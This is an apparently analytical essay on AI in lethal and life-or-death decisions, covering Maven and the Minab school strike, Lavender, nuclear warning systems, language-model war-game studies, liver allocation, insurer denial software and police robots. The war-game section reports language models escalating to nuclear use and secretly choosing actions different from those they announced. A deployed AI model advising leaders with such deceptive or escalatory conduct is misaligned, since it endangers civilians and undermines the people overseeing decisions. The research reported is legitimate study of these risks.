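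Journalists disagree about what Claude did inside Maven. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Defense One says Claude does not directly recommend targets and works more like a sophisticated interface to Maven's other models. According to CSIS, computer-vision models find the objects, while language models answer questions in plain English, suggest courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The evidence that Claude was part of Maven is strong, but nobody has publicly established what it contributed to any particular strike. If Military Times is right about the legal drafts, a lawyer who starts from one is a less independent check on the targeting system that wrote it.

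CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before, and argues that the system can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. Its most striking evidence comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a cell of about 20 people matched one that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The exercises show higher productivity but provide little evidence about mistakes. Twenty people working for 24 hours without a break could give each of 1,000 targets an average of just under half an hour of one person's time. However, CENTCOM may have had many more reviewers and may have examined many of the targets before the war.

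On the first day, an American missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Published death tolls range from 157 to 175, and most of the dead were children. The building had belonged to a neighbouring naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016, and by the time of the strike the school had its own website. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, and the imagery was seven years old.

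The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, drawing on Bloomberg's account of the findings, reports that no available evidence shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the claim that Maven recommended the site. Former military officials blamed people for feeding the system outdated data, and retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. It is not clear from either view what that person examined.

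Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that CENTCOM personnel relied heavily on Maven and apparently expected it to identify stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, the personnel were relying on a check that Palantir never agreed to provide.

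The database error was years old, so a slower process might not have prevented the strike on the school. Defense One's argument that targeting had outpaced validation is plausible but unproven until the Pentagon says who reviewed this target and for how long. It seems clear, though, that a few minutes on the school's website would have been more useful than another hour with the same database record.

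### When a second look helps

Besides automation bias, Wood and colleagues mention action bias, a preference for acting over holding back, as a common objection to decision-support software. They also warn that how a system frames options can weaken judgement. For example, a ranked list of strikes can lead people to consider only which strike to choose, because the list may not include the option of not striking.

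B. said his unit checked Lavender's recommendations more carefully at first but stopped doing so after concluding that the system was usually right. At the reported error rate, an officer who handled 40 names a day would see about four wrong ones. With only a voice check, he would recognise few of them, so the system would seem more reliable than it was. B. also gave a reason for relying on it, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. He might have been right, but the published accounts give no error rate for the manual procedure that Lavender replaced.

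Distrust can also do harm. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 people as targets, 100 of them wrongly. The table compares four imaginary reviewers. The second and third each wrongly reject 5% of the correct names, but the second catches only 10% of the wrong names, while the third catches 80%.

| Reviewer | Wrong names approved | Correct names approved | Share of approvals that are wrong | Share of names refused |
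|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0% |
| Rereads the system's own data | 90 | 855 | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| Checks independent evidence | 20 | 855 | 2.3% | 12.5% |
| Distrusts the system and refuses half at random | 50 | 450 | 10% | 50% |

A reviewer who distrusts the machine's recommendations approves fewer wrong names, but also fewer correct ones in the same proportion, so each approval is still as likely to be wrong.

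The reviewer with independent evidence does much better than the system alone, but still needs the system. If the same reviewer had to assess 10,000 people without it, 200 of them militants, and made errors at the same rates, he or she would approve 190 militants and 1,960 others, so about 91% of the approvals would be wrong. The software shortens the list, which makes the reviewer's errors matter less. The reviewer can then remove errors that the software cannot detect, but this benefit disappears if both make the same mistakes.

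How much trust is reasonable also depends on the target. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60% of the time. It also quotes Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, as saying that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

### Possible remedies

A compulsory delay would give reviewers time, but how much it would hinder military operations depends on the target. A mobile missile launcher may leave within minutes, while a building that has been in a database for ten years will usually still be there tomorrow. For fixed sites, a waiting period would often be a minor hindrance, and staff could complete it before a war begins. Commanders will still resist, since Cooper presents acting faster than the enemy as a main benefit of AI. In Global Issues' *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in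 warfare* (2026), Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that the role of human judgement shrinks as the time between finding a target and striking it gets shorter.

A second reviewer helps only if they work from different evidence. If two people each miss half of the wrong targets independently, a quarter get past both, but if the second only rereads the first person's file, half may still get through. The IDF's rules already require a second approval, but this would not help if both officers relied on the same intelligence. American doctrine has a separate procedure, target vetting, to check the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. The Decoder reports that it is optional and that nobody has established whether CENTCOM used it before Minab. Making vetting compulsory for fixed sites is one of the more obvious reforms.

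Software could supply some of the independent evidence. Targeting experts have suggested automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. This check might well have found the school in Minab. It would help less with Lavender's errors, because no public map shows who is carrying a particular phone.

Displaying the system's uncertainty could help if it is the kind of uncertainty that matters to the decision. A vision model could assign high confidence to the shape of a building and have no information about its current use. For a site like Minab, a reviewer would learn more from the dates of the newest image and the last human confirmation than from a confidence score. When the target is a person, the useful figure is the share of people with similar ratings who turned out to be militants when someone investigated. But officers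 soon learn to click past warnings that appear on every target.

Audits of refusal rates are easy to do and would expose the worst cases. If a unit approves thousands of recommendations and refuses none, its review probably does nothing. But a reasonable refusal rate is weak evidence of careful review, since an officer who refused 12.5% of the names at random would have the same rate as the careful reviewer in the table. Auditors could test reviewers better by adding known errors to the queue, with a safeguard to prevent any strike on them, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Auditors would also have to track what happens to the officers who refuse most often. If those officers lose promotions, or if commanders keep demanding a fixed number of targets by morning, other officers will learn to approve the recommendations.

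## Automation in nuclear warning and launch decisions

A leader warned of a nuclear attack, like an officer checking a list of targets, must decide whether to accept a machine's output. The leader has only minutes to do so, and an error could kill millions of people. No nuclear-armed state publishes its full launch procedure, but official documents and the recollections of former officers agree on the general sequence.

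### From the first sensor reading to the launch order

Detection is the most automated step. Satellites pick up the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars track the missile later in its flight. Since the Cold War, computers have filtered this data, raised the alarm and calculated where missiles would land.

Duty crews confirm an alarm by checking it against data from a different kind of sensor, because sunlight can cause a false alarm on an infrared satellite but not on a radar. They then assess whether the equipment is working and whether an attack is plausible given everything else they know. In November 1979, American screens showed a massive Soviet attack after data from a training scenario got into the warning computers. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert.

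If the threat looks real, commanders brief the leader and present options that planners prepared long before. The leader then decides. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. The order travels as a short coded message over electronic networks, and crews in silos and submarines authenticate it before they launch.

AI could be used at almost every step of nuclear warning and launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, who said that AI was already used in some parts of nuclear command. They discussed using it to watch for launches, advise the president, draft war plans and reroute messages when links fail. The most far-reaching use they discussed was a fully automated launch authority. The participants thought AI in weapons research might be fairly low-risk,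 but saw extreme risks in AI that supports launch decisions.

Some supporters of military AI also oppose automating launch decisions. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a crisis might escalate, but expects the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions to outweigh the benefits.

Even if AI were kept out of the launch decision, it would still affect the leader's reasoning. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in ordinary military systems, including Project Maven, can give leaders false confidence in their information. For example, if an error by an image-recognition model that nobody considers a nuclear system leads to a false report that enemy missile launchers have left their bases, a leader who has seen that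 report will find a later missile warning easier to believe.

### How many minutes a leader has

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile from a submarine near the coast might take 10. The table gives assumed round figures, in minutes after launch, for the steps between launch and impact, because the real ones are secret and vary with the target. The submarine figures are based on staff hurrying every step.

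| Event | 30-minute flight | 10-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the rocket engines | 1 | 1 |
| The duty crew reports a probable attack | 4 | 3 |
| The leader and advisers are on the line | 8 | 4 |
| The briefing ends | 10 | 5 |
| Last moment to send an order and get missiles away | 22 | 6 |
| The first warhead lands | 30 | 10 |
| **Time left for the decision** | **12** | **1** |

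If the briefing in the submarine case were not rushed, it would end as the warhead landed. Even in the other case, the leader may not have the full 12 minutes. If aides need six more minutes to reach a sleeping leader, only six remain. If radar confirmation arrives at minute 13, the leader has nine minutes with both kinds of evidence. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide.

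The deadline applies only to a leader who wants to launch before the enemy's warheads arrive. A state with missile submarines at sea can wait, because those submarines would survive an attack on its silos. Much of the time pressure therefore comes from vulnerable weapons and leaders, and faster software would not make either less vulnerable.

AI could still help by combining sensor data and preparing the briefing faster. If this saved three minutes, the leader in the submarine case would have four minutes instead of one. But four minutes is still too short to examine how the software reached its conclusion. If the screen shows "attack, 98% confidence", the easiest course is to treat the assessment as settled and discuss only the response. A person would still give the order, but the software would have made the most important judgement, which is whether an attack is under way.

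The time saved by automation might not give leaders longer to decide. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* claims that new systems in all nine nuclear-armed states are designed to shorten the interval between detection and decision. That is a sweeping claim about some very secretive programmes, but the concern behind it is reasonable, because a military that can prepare a response sooner may also come to expect a decision sooner. One panellist at a meeting convened by the Federation of American Scientists said that delay can calm a crisis, since talking to an adversary through human channels slows both sides down.

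### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from new Soviet warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that he had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

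Petrov's job was to report what the system showed. He had no launch button, though popular accounts say he saved the world by refusing to press one. If he had reported an attack, officers above him would still have had to assess it before the Soviet leadership decided anything. Nobody knows what they would have done, but the danger was real because relations with Washington were very bad that month, after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner.

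Petrov relied on his idea of what an attack would look like, which was not in the satellite data. His reasoning could have been wrong, because an enemy who wanted to kill the leadership by surprise might well have started with a few missiles. He later put his confidence at about 50-50.

A calculation shows why doubt was reasonable anyway. Suppose the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, and a warning system catches 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real. If AI cut false alarms by 90%, about 9% would be real. Adding an independent second sensor with the original system's error rates would help far more, because about 91% of the alarms raised by both would be real.

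These figures are invented, but they suggest that AI would be most useful as a separate program that checks the raw data for signs of a false alarm. Software that merges satellite and radar data into one score would be less safe, because a single error in it would affect both, which could destroy the independence that makes the second sensor valuable. The calculation also shows why a crisis is so dangerous. If the chance of attack that day is one in 1,000, an alarm from the original system alone is right about half the time, so the leader has good reason both to believe it and to doubt it.

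### Perimeter and the case for automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand", so that it could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. It entered service in the mid-1980s. Its best-documented part is a set of command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and, in flight, broadcast launch orders to other missiles.

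Most of what outsiders know about the rest of the Perimeter system comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear communications. By his account, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. It would then monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions and check whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it detected explosions and could not reach the General Staff, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker.

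Yarynich said that the officers in the bunker had to decide whether to launch, contrary to the legend that Perimeter would fire without any human decision. The journalist David Hoffman reported that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. No public evidence establishes how it works today or how free the officers would be to refuse.

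The argument for automatic retaliation is that it would deter an enemy who hopes to win by killing the few people who can order a response, because killing them would no longer prevent one. Automation may also make the threat more believable, since an enemy could otherwise gamble that a leader might see no point in killing millions more people after an attack. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control.

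Yarynich thought that Perimeter could also make leaders more patient. A leader who knows that retaliation is certain can wait to see whether any warheads land instead of launching on an ambiguous warning. This is a good argument for making sure that a launch order can still be given after the leader is killed, but a much weaker one for removing people from the decision, since surviving officers with command rockets, or submarines at sea, provide the same assurance.

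The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, and a threat cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it.

The danger of a false alarm depends on what triggers the system. A machine that launched on satellite warning alone would have treated the reflections of 1983 as an attack. A system that waits for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter reportedly does, would avoid that error, but an accidental nuclear detonation during a communications failure could still meet both conditions. A cyberattacker could also meet them, without a launch code, by feeding false readings to the sensors and cutting the lines to headquarters. Keeping the system off the internet would make this harder, but would not stop an insider or a supplier who tampered with the equipment.

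An adversary might also mistake switching on the system during a crisis for preparation for a first strike, because a state about to attack would want protection against retaliation. The Federation of American Scientists describes a related danger, in which a country fears that an attacker's AI will find its hidden missiles and feels pressure to use them before it loses them. This would give the country more reason to automate its own response. Full automation seems to add little deterrence for a state whose submarines can already survive an attack, and it removes the last person who might recognise a mistake.

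### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, to leave decisions about using nuclear weapons to people. The United States and China did so jointly in 2024. Language models could still shape the advice leaders receive. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that fear of AI launching weapons has distracted policymakers from more realistic threats.

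The first experiments used much older models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up 0.13% to 0.21% of the actions taken by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat, and about 7% of the actions taken by a version of GPT-4 without safety training. Countries increased their military capacity under every model, even in the scenario that began without a conflict.

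Payne's 2026 study produced far more alarming figures. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one, and only the side that had made the move knew this was unintended.

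At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Threats of strategic nuclear attack occurred in 76%. All-out war was rare, and only Gemini deliberately chose it. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice after the accident rule escalated lesser nuclear actions, although some of the paper's footnotes describe these cases as the model's own choices. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession.

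Deadlines seemed to make nuclear use much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the effect of time pressure cannot be fully separated from that of the story. The rules probably also encouraged escalation, because they gave territory to the side that escalated further, and a large enough lead in territory won the game.

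*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers some evidence that the goals given to models affect whether they escalate. In its game, models played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. With no assigned objectives, the models avoided war, even when one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. The researchers ran each version only a few times, and the models wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so the researchers cannot say which difference from Payne's design explains the different results.

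Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look for an explanation in the training data instead. Writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence requires it, while their private doubts rarely reach a training set. Both explanations could be right, since a model might learn aggressive strategies from its training data and use them mainly when someone tells it to win.

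In the largest test so far, Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers but a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%.

That result conflicts with Payne's less than it appears to, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in about 47% of games (1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47). For that figure to reach 95%, the chance per choice would have to be about 9%. The difference in counting therefore explains part of the gap, and differences in rules, scenarios and models presumably explain much of the rest.

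Inconsistency may be a worse fault in an adviser than aggression. Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The average share of nuclear threats and strikes was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States, although real differences in doctrine might justify some of that gap. The same researchers report that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

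None of these experiments closely resembles real nuclear command. The models did not have to work out whether a radar was faulty, had no staff to argue with, and faced no consequences. Payne suggests that human restraint may rest partly on fear, which the models lack. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their figures cannot show whether the models are more aggressive than the officials they might advise. Panda and Reddie argue more broadly that games between models produce data about models but little evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

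The more likely danger, which Rivera and colleagues raised in 2024, is that leaders will come to rely on a model's advice and carry it out with very little deliberation. Testing for this would require a war game with human players. Researchers could mix false alarms with real attacks in the game, much as auditors could plant known errors among recommended targets, and give players acting as a leader and a small staff ten minutes to respond to a model's assessment of each.

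## Medical and police decisions over life

Nuclear launch procedures are secret, but the UK publishes the policy that determines who is offered a donor liver. Insurers use software to help decide which care to pay for, and American police have killed a man with a robot. In these civilian cases, the public can often find out what information went into a decision, who could have overruled it and whether the person affected could object.

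### Who receives a donor liver

There are not enough donated livers for everyone who needs one. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the UK has since 2018 ranked most adult patients with a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score, which is meant to give each liver to the patient who will benefit most. The formula uses 21 facts about the patient, including age and severity of illness, and seven about the donor, according to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*. A computer calculates new scores for each liver, which is offered to the patient with the highest score.

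The patient's doctors can decline a liver they think unsuitable, but they usually cannot give it to another of their patients. The national scheme does not cover livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. These go to the nearest transplant centre, and its doctors choose the recipient.

According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the health service considered three goals for the scheme. It could have given priority to the sickest patients, to minimize deaths on the waiting list, or to the patients likely to live longest with a new liver. It chose a third goal, benefit, which is the difference between a patient's predicted survival with the transplant and without it, counting only the next five years. Patients therefore rank high if they would probably die soon without a liver and do well with one.

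That limit can decide who gets a liver. Suppose one liver would suit both Anna, who is 63, and Ben, who is 30. A transplant would increase Anna's remaining life from one year to ten, and Ben's from three years to 30.

| Years counted | Anna's gain | Ben's gain | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 | Anna |
| 12 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 12 − 3 = 9 | Neither |
| 20 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 20 − 3 = 17 | Ben |

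The medical facts are the same in every row. With a five-year limit, the formula credits both patients with five years after the transplant, so the ranking depends only on who would die sooner without one.

The real score uses probabilities, but its predictions follow a similar pattern. Among patients assessed at Scotland's liver transplant unit between 2002 and 2023, it predicted a median survival without a transplant of 263 days for those aged 60 or over and 861 days for those aged 25 to 49. With a transplant, the predictions were almost equal, at 1,599 and 1,573 days. The older patients therefore scored nearly twice as high, although they were no sicker by standard measures of liver disease.

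Patient groups object to this. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) argues that the five-year cap underestimates the benefit for younger people and that the years beyond it should count for more. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose before 40. In BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, Olive McGowan, the chief nurse of NHS Blood and Transplant, replies that the service must prevent deaths on the waiting list. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, adds that any change in favour of one group will disadvantage another.

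Menon is right about the trade-off, but the critics are right that the five-year limit is a choice about whose years count. The health service would still have to decide how many years to include even if predictions were more accurate. Better predictions would help with a different problem. The score may misjudge how long younger patients can survive without a transplant, because data on people who stay on the waiting list are limited and biased.

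PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft of the official review in September 2025, reports that the draft recommended against using age as an unadjusted variable. The draft also proposed a needs-based score that includes quality of life, along with a tool for calculating patients' scores and an appeals process for priority. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* says that the review is complete and moving into implementation. Implementation could be slow, since PSC Support complains that adjustments agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

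The UK already has a national appeals panel, but it considers whether patients outside the standard criteria may join the waiting list. Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation*, counted 149 appeals between 2011 and 2020. The proposed appeals process matters because patients already on the list may have a different complaint, that the formula has ranked them too low.

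Public pressure can change an allocation rule faster. On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult donor hearts from the following week. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that the old rules placed children behind adults when the donor was 16 or older. Doctors and families knew the rule, so they could organise against it, and the article reports that they had protested because children waited five times longer.

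### Software that copies a medic's priorities

Army medics also ration treatment, but they have only minutes to decide and no agreed formula. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up its "In the Moment" programme to develop software for these decisions. DARPA (2022) planned to spend two years on triage in small units and then 18 months on mass-casualty events. Kitware, one of the contractors, reports in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) that the second phase began in April 2025 and departed from this plan by extending the work to cybersecurity.

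Experienced medics can agree about the injuries and still disagree about whom to treat first. One might treat the patient most likely to survive, and another the patient in most immediate danger. Researchers in DARPA's In the Moment programme give people and software the same scenarios and measure how closely the software's choices reflect a trusted person's priorities. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, presents the resulting "alignment score" as a way to establish appropriate trust, by which he means a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm.

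In October 2025, British military medics took part in trials at two bases in England. The UK government says the trials explored whether people delegate more readily to a person or machine that shares their priorities. Kitware claims in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that its software matched human decision-makers on several attributes and earned higher trust ratings than baseline models.

Even if that claim holds up, trust ratings don't measure whether more patients would live. A medic might delegate to software that makes the same mistakes he does. The programme also measures whether the medic accepts the software. The wounded soldier may have different priorities, but has no say and no time to appeal. A useful test would compare survival in realistic exercises with and without the software, and check how often medics overrule it when it is wrong.

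### When software helps to refuse care

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans for older Americans, funded largely by the US government. Their insurers decide how long to pay for nursing care after a hospital stay. The largest dispute about software in these decisions concerns nH Predict, a tool developed by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary NaviHealth.

According to a lawsuit summarised in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of six million patients to estimate how long the patient should stay in care. The families behind the suit allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off payment and disciplined employees who departed from them. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His family says the insurer stopped paying while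 his muscles were still weak, rejected his appeal and left him with costs of about $150,000 before he died.

NaviHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*, its spokesperson calls the tool a guide to the care a patient may need and says that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Federal rules require insurers to consider the individual patient and have a physician review any refusal made on medical grounds, so in principle a doctor can always override the software.

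No court has decided which account is true. The trial judge dismissed several claims because federal law pre-empted them, but let the families pursue UnitedHealth for breach of contract because the company had promised in its own documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The court did not require the company to disclose the source code or data, and it postponed deciding whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

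The families want to represent other policyholders too. In their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that members overpaid because they did not get the review their plans promised. The court has not yet certified a class, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. In May, the court gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification, and it expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

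The best independent evidence comes from the US health department's inspector general, whose *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. NaviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14% of those it handled. Insurers reversed 97% of the refusals that patients appealed. However, the published summary does not mention nH Predict, and it covers admissions, whereas the lawsuit is mostly about ending stays early.

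These figures also help in judging the lawsuit's best-known claim, that the tool has a "90% error rate". The families base that number on the share of appealed refusals that insurers reversed, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Suppose naviHealth receives 1,000 requests and refuses 140. If patients appeal 18% of those, the average across all the insurers, about 25 refusals go to appeal and 24 are reversed. If the 115 refusals that nobody appealed were all correct, about 17% of the 140 were wrong. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the figure is 97%. The appeals are therefore evidence of a serious problem, but they aren't enough to measure its size. An auditor could estimate it by having independent doctors review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

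Medicare itself has been running a pilot in six states since January 2026 that uses AI to review some treatments in advance. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has sued for records of how the pilot performs, and that licensed clinicians must make every decision not to pay. As with target approval, requiring human review does little good if reviewers rush. CBS News cites a ProPublica investigation that found doctors at another insurer, Cigna, rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months.

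### A trial in which an AI warning saved lives

A randomised trial in Taiwan, published by Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, shows what medical AI can achieve by directing a doctor's attention to patients who may need more care. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. In the intervention group, software read each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and warned the physician if it predicted a high risk of death. Physicians received no warnings about patients in the control group, and they decided on treatment in both groups.

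Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in the intervention group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one fewer death per 140 patients. The estimated reduction in the risk of death was 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 30%, so the true benefit could be very small. Most of the reduction occurred among patients the software rated as high-risk, as one would expect if the warnings caused it.

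The trial is much stronger evidence than an accuracy figure because it compared deaths with and without the software. But it doesn't show that a similar model could safely be used to refuse care. A false warning in Taiwan took some staff time and perhaps led to an unnecessary test, while a mistaken refusal can send a patient home too early. A warning also gives a physician a reason to examine the patient, whereas an insurer's employee may never meet the person whose care is ending.

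### Police robots and the right to life

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot dead five police officers in Dallas, Texas. After hours of failed negotiations, police attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it towards him by remote control and detonated the explosive, killing him. This was probably the first time American police had deliberately killed someone with a robot.

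Police officers, not the robot, selected Johnson and decided when to attack. Officers relied on what they had seen and heard during the standoff, the police chief approved the plan, and an operator could have stopped the robot at any point before the explosion. Johnson could have surrendered but had no other way to challenge the decision. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

A California law required local governments to approve policies for military-style police equipment. On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted for a policy that would have let police kill with remotely controlled robots if there was an imminent risk of death to the public or officers that outweighed any other option for using force. Only a few senior officers could have authorised it. After protests, the board reversed itself a week later, barred lethal use and sent the question back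 to a committee.

Both sides in San Francisco assumed that a person would operate the robot, so they were not arguing about autonomy. Supporters wanted police to be able to stop a mass shooter without sending officers into gunfire. Opponents feared that having a machine for killing would make it easier for police to kill. A robot can also weaken the case for killing, because an officer steering it from another room doesn't have to shoot in self-defence and can often wait, unless the gunman threatens someone else.

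That difference matters under human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary killing, and UN principles adopted in 1990 allow police to use firearms with intent to kill only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Police must normally identify themselves and give a warning first. They must also judge what the particular person is about to do, and use less force if that would be enough.

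The law of war permits more killing than the law governing police. A soldier may generally attack an enemy combatant because of his status, even if he is asleep and threatens nobody. The law of war also tolerates some expected civilian deaths, subject to proportionality. Police may not kill someone because of his status. They usually work where the state can arrest and try a suspect, so they may kill him only if those means would fail to protect someone's life.

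An autonomous police weapon would have to recognise an armed man and judge whether he was about to shoot, whether he had understood a warning, and whether talking or waiting might work. Recognising guns more reliably would help with only a small part of this.

The duty to protect life also covers the planning of an operation. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights considered a case in which British soldiers had killed three IRA members in Gibraltar. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the suspects could detonate a car bomb by remote control, and the soldiers honestly believed it. The suspects were unarmed and had no detonator. The court did not fault the soldiers for shooting, but it found that the UK had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. The same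 reasoning would apply to a police force that gave officers a computer's threat assessment as if it were certain.

### What the EU requires of human overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. These include software that prioritises patients in emergency care and software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential healthcare services. Providers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

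These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, including many medical devices.

The Act has gaps even after those dates. Its list of high-risk uses covers pricing and risk assessment in health insurance, but may not cover a private insurer's refusal to pay for a particular patient's care. For law enforcement, the list includes profiling suspects and assessing evidence, but not the use of force.

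The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Triage software built only for army medics would be exempt, but the Act would apply if a civilian hospital in the EU adopted it. Lavender or an autonomous drone would also be exempt, so the EU's most detailed rules on human oversight do not cover the systems designed to help kill people.

### How much an appeal can repair

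Whether an appeal can protect someone depends on how quickly the harm happens and whether anyone can undo it.

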